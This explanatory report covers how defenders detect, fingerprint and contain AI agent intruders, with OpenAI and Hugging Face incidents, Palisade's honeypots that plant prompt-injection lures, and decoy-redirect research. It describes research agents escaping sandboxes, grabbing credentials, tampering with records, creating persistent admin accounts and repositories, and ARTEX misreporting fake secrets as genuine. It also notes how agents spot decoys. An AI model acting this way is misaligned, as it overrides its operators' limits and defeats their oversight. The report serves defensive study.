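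This default suits a test better than a working business. Pausing an evaluation may waste some computing time, but shutting down Larkfield's booking system after every unexplained alert would do more harm than many attacks. Larkfield could apply the default only to its testing agents.

### Giving agents their own identities and logs

Many of these problems are easier to solve if each agent has its own identity. If Larkfield's scheduling agent uses a clerk's account, nobody can reliably separate its actions from hers. If the agent has its own account, an investigator can see at once that it was reading the billing database, and can suspend the agent without locking the clerk out.

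Having all of a company's agents share a single identity would repeat OpenAI's mistake with the shared login. A separate identity for each run of an agent is more useful, because defenders can tie it to a task and to the person who approved it. It can also expire when the task ends, so an attacker who finds the credential later can't use it.

Removing a shared login isn't enough if the system also allows anonymous access, which leaves even less informative records than a shared login does. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research jobs on 5 and 6 July. Two days later, agents were exchanging messages through a part of the repository that, according to Willison, required no login.

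Tailscale recommends tying each identity to the machine that is supposed to hold it. The machine gets a short-lived, signed statement of what it is from the cloud platform it runs on. Tailscale checks the statement and grants only the access assigned to that kind of machine. This leaves no reusable key to copy to an outside computer, and the 181 machines joined Hugging Face's network using a key copied that way. The method wouldn't have stopped an attacker who already controlled a genuine testing machine, because the cloud platform would have issued that machine a valid statement.

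Another approach is to keep credentials away from the agent. The agent sends its request to an intermediary, which adds the credential and passes the request on. The agent then has no password to leak or post on a message board, and the intermediary can record every attempt to use a credential. But the intermediary becomes an attractive target. OpenAI's agents attacked their software repository because it was one of the few services they could reach.

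Tailscale sells products for both approaches, so it has an interest in recommending them. It admits that few of its customers had adopted them and that it should have made the safer options easier to find. SANS ISC, whose account includes no such product, similarly advises giving software the least access it needs, keeping its credentials short-lived, and watching for machine identities that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human".

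For Larkfield, a useful log entry would link the agent's run and its task to the identity it used, the tool it called and the system it contacted. It should also show who approved the task. With that information, an investigator could trace a strange database query back to a person, or find that the trail stops at a credential nobody issued.

The agent shouldn't be able to change this log. The tampering that OpenAI found in its agents' records didn't affect the logs its monitoring software reads. But on 19 July, agents obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, along with more than 950 other secrets. A copy of the log on a separate system, under credentials that no agent can reach, would preserve the evidence even if an agent took control of the surrounding systems.

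OpenAI's plans combine several of these measures. It is setting a common standard for monitoring identities and network traffic across its research systems, adding sensors to individual machines, and planting decoys that should alert staff when touched. Decoys are especially useful against the base-rate problem because legitimate work rarely involves touching them, so they produce few false alarms. They don't show whether an intruder is internal or external, since one of the company's own agents may open the same fake file while exploring. An investigator would still need to trace the action to an identity and a task.

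## How defenders recognise and cut off AI attackers

Once Larkfield Freight's analysts know that an intruder is an outsider, they may also want to know whether it is a person, a script or an AI agent. They can often detect the intrusion without knowing this. The security company Elastic compared each stage of the Hugging Face attack with its own detection rules and found that they already covered that kind of behaviour. Elastic sells those rules, though, and an alarm doesn't guarantee that anyone responds in time.

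The answer matters more when Larkfield decides how to respond. An agent may be one of hundreds using the same stolen password, so blocking that one agent may achieve little. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the provider may be able to close the attacker's account.

### Signs of an agent

A high rate of actions can rule out a single person typing, but it can't distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary script. Agents can also appear slow in the records they leave. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, investigators recovered 7,677 actions from 11 July, the busiest day of the attack. That averages about five a minute, which a human team could match for a few hours. The true rate was probably higher, since some actions left no record.

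Many attempts at once are a similarly ambiguous sign of an AI attacker. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded in May 2026. The intruder stole two cloud credentials, used them from 11 internet addresses and copied a database in under an hour. Sysdig judged that an AI agent had led the attack once the intruder was inside. But criminals have long used scripts and networks of hijacked computers to spread attacks over many addresses, and a human team can divide the work.

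Defenders can learn more from how an intruder replaces a failed approach. Hugging Face's investigators, quoted by Willison (2026), concluded that agents let an attacker test many more routes and replace failed ones much faster. A script can also move quickly, but it follows a list that somebody wrote in advance. Larkfield should therefore look for attempts that use information its systems have only just revealed.

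*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a decoy server. An agent sent an empty opening request, and the server refused it with an error message listing the required details. Two seconds later the agent sent a complete request. A person probably couldn't have done this so fast, and a script could have done it only if its author had expected that error.

Invented details can also reveal that an attacker is an AI agent. When the decoy asked visitors which model they were running on, agents using 13 of the 15 models tested named the same retired Claude model at least once. One agent running on Grok 4.6 gave 69 different answers in 123 attempts. But most invented details look like ordinary wrong guesses to a victim. If an agent makes up a password for Larkfield's billing database, the log shows a failed login, just as it would for a script trying common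 passwords. People also lie on forms, and someone who knew which false model names agents often give could copy them.

### Palisade Research's decoy servers

A language model may follow an instruction it reads in text, while a script will not. Reworr and Volkov (2024), of the AI risk research organisation Palisade Research, used this difference in *LLM Agent Honeypot* to look for AI agents among the attackers that constantly probe servers on the internet. They put decoy servers at 10 internet addresses in several countries and hid messages for language models in the welcome text, in files and in the output of common commands. One message was a request to enter a made-up command. If a visitor entered it, the server prompted the visitor to reveal its original instructions.

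A human attacker could read the message and play along, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response times. In their own tests, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most automated attacks on the decoys were just as fast as the agents, so timing couldn't separate agents from scripts. They therefore counted a visitor as a confirmed agent only if it followed the message and answered quickly.

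In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts. Eight of these, or about one in a million, may have come from AI agents. In one session, the visitor followed the message and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. In another, the visitor also followed the message but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think this was probably a person. They don't report how many of the eight passed both tests.

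With so few detections, a handful of curious people could have inflated the count. If one attempt in a million came from a person who obeyed the message, there would be about eight false positives. The count could also be too low, because an agent that ignored the message would have looked like a script. The decoys imitated only one kind of remote login service, so they couldn't detect agents that attacked websites.

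The figure is now mainly of historical interest. By the autumn of 2026, Amazon's decoys were recording ARTEX campaigns that lasted for weeks.

### Decoys for newer models

Planted instructions have become less reliable since then. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues found that such instructions often fail against newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and alert the agent to the trap. Their decoys instead ask for information that a real service might require. One offers valuable keys, but a visitor must first name the model it runs on and write a short record explaining why it needs the keys.

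Agents gave their true model name at some point in 89% of runs, but gave at least one false name in 32%. The team ignored the names of retired models and obvious placeholders, then took the first name that remained, which was correct in 89% of runs. When the team told agents to hide their identity, the names became useless, but the written records still helped identify the model because models differ in their wording and in the details they include.

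Using names and writing together, the team picked the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92% of runs on two decoys, compared with about 7% for guessing. In separate tests, the team identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs, using signs such as how long the harness waited for a slow reply.

These are laboratory results, and the team already knew that every visitor was an agent. The method for analysing writing picks the closest known model, so it would also assign a model to human writing. It is therefore better at identifying which model an attacker uses than at detecting that the attacker is an AI. Identifying the model could still help Larkfield know which company to contact.

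Attackers can also tell their agents how to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attack agent correctly identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when its instructions described what to look for, and 19% of the time when they didn't.

### Moving an attacker to a copy

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used decoys to protect a real application. Before an attack, two AI agents study the application's code and plan lures such as fake pages and credentials. If a visitor uses a lure, or sends a typical attack to a part of the application that the agents had marked as risky, ordinary software redirects all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy. The planning typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 per application.

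| Attacker | Tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, with lures and copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 used to develop the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX | 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

This is strong evidence for the approach, although the two zeros are less certain than they look. Only 31 of the 40 defended ARTEX runs in the second row were valid. Across both ARTEX experiments, 30 of the tasks that ARTEX solved without the defence also had a valid defended run. ARTEX succeeded in none of these 30, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.6%.

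ARTEX was still as good at hacking, and in about half of the defended runs its exploit worked, but on the copy instead of the real application. The defence therefore depends on identifying the attacker before it sends a working exploit to the real one. A second version of the defence, in which a model added new lures during the attack, did not do significantly better.

The lures would also have misled anyone who read ARTEX's reports. Across both versions, ARTEX presented a planted fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those cases, it labelled another item a decoy in the same report.

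The test made it easy to follow an attacker because all of the attacker's requests reached the application through a separate channel. On the open internet, an attacker that changed its identity would look like a new visitor. Software that tracked visitors by address would have treated Sysdig's intruder as 11 different visitors. A group of agents that shared messages could be even harder to catch, since one agent could touch a lure and warn the rest.

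### What providers and victims see

An AI provider and a victim each have about half of the evidence.

| Question | AI provider | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Who is behind the agent? | An account and its network address, either of which may be stolen | Usually only the last machine used |
| What was it told to do? | The prompts, including any cover story | Nothing, unless it obtains the attacker's files |
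| Which model is it? | Known | Has to be inferred |
| Did the attack work? | Mostly what the agent reported | Logins, queries and data leaving the network |
| Who else is under attack? | Other targets pursued from the same accounts | Nobody, unless others share their findings |

Anthropic used request rates as evidence that GTG-1002's agents were working on their own. It also found that Claude was taking in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was sorting through stolen data and not explaining things to a person. A law firm summarising thousands of contracts would produce the same imbalance, so the pattern is suspicious only alongside the prompts and the targets.

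When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider can see their prompts or notice that the same group is attacking ten other firms. The victim's logs and decoys still work, because they record what reaches the target whichever model sent it. Larkfield might work out which open-weight model the attacker was using, but the model's developer couldn't switch it off.

### Using AI to reconstruct an attack

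Hugging Face's investigators ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to build a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from distractions. The company estimates that this took hours, when such work would usually take days. According to its later account, which Schneier quotes, an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, also helped decode most of the hidden instructions the attackers had sent.

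The investigators turned to GLM-5.2 after first trying leading commercial models. Their analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the commercial providers' filters blocked the requests because they didn't distinguish between investigating an attack and carrying one out. GTG-1002's operators had exploited the same weakness by posing as legitimate testers.

Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also meant that no stolen credentials left the company. It now advises others to choose and test such a model before an attack. That is harder for a firm like Larkfield, which may not own suitable hardware and may have nobody who can run a large model during an emergency. Larkfield could arrange in advance for a security company to run one for it.

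Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the GTG-1002 case. A provider controls its own filters, so it can let its staff do work that it would block for a customer.

Hugging Face checked its reconstruction of what happened by matching the agents' logs with its own platform's records, which matters because a model can misread a log. It has published no error rate for the reconstruction.

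### Why stopping one agent isn't enough

Stopping an agent does not remove the passwords, tools and messages it has shared. After the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack stopped on 12 July, other agents copied source code using access the coordinators had gathered.

OpenAI's first clean-up, when it replaced the compromised repository in early July, failed for related reasons. OpenAI's report records three failed attempts to get online through the new repository on 6 July. But agents found another route less than 47 hours after the new repository came into service. On 9 July they also obtained anonymous access tokens from the new repository that were valid for a year.

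The second clean-up was much broader. It began more than five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, and in that time agents took full control of a machine underneath the repository.

During the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff:

- disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages;
- removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created;
- shut down six programs that agents had started on OpenAI's cloud systems.

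The repositories and accounts would have outlasted the agents that made them. Agents in a separate test had shown this the day before, when they regained control with a key left over from earlier runs.

OpenAI also blocked all ExploitGym runs, began rebuilding the compromised systems and eventually removed the repository from the test environment. It asked Hugging Face to replace the stolen credentials. Deleting the agents' public files required a separate process because the files were in a storage account on another company's service.

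OpenAI had shut down the research model's family by 23 July, but found and stopped one more version on 29 July. Stopping all the known copies therefore took 10 days from the first stopped test, even though OpenAI owned the models and most of the systems involved. Larkfield could remove a criminal's agents from its own network, but not from the attacker's machines or other victims' systems.

### Limiting shared access

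Short-lived credentials give a group of agents less time to use what one of them steals. A credential stolen at a random point in its life has, on average, half of that life left, which is six months for a one-year token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. But the agents at Hugging Face posted their first stolen company credentials within 26 minutes, so a one-hour token might still have worked when others read the message.

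Some of the credentials the agents took were temporary credentials belonging to Hugging Face's worker machines, so expiry offered limited protection while the agents controlled those machines. Limiting what a credential could do was more effective in at least one case. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol used a worker's temporary credentials to read information about that machine, but OpenAI found that Hugging Face's systems refused the agent's requests for wider access.

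The case for giving each agent its own credential rests mostly on reasoning, because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has compared similar attacks with and without separate credentials.

The evidence on blocking outbound connections is also mixed. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents took control of the machine running its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then went through the repository, which was allowed to make outside connections. A company therefore has to restrict both the agent's own connection and every service that can make connections on its behalf.

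OpenAI has since added separate restrictions around each sandbox and around the wider network, so that a single mistake shouldn't let agents escape. Its riskiest tests are allowed to connect only to a service that supplies stored copies of web content. These changes address the route the agents used, but OpenAI's August report includes no test of whether they would stop a similar group of agents.

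The July incident might have been shorter if Hugging Face and OpenAI had exchanged technical traces sooner. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July listed no traces, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day. If Hugging Face had already found the address of OpenAI's repository in its records and shared it then, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to examine its own agents two days before they regained administrator control. The published accounts don't establish when Hugging Face found that address.

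Addresses help defenders track criminals only briefly, because an agent can switch to another one in seconds. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that defenders could follow the same software from one attack to the next by identifying its model and harness. A harness takes more work to replace than an address, so identifying it might stay useful for longer, but they have tested their method only on agents they ran themselves.
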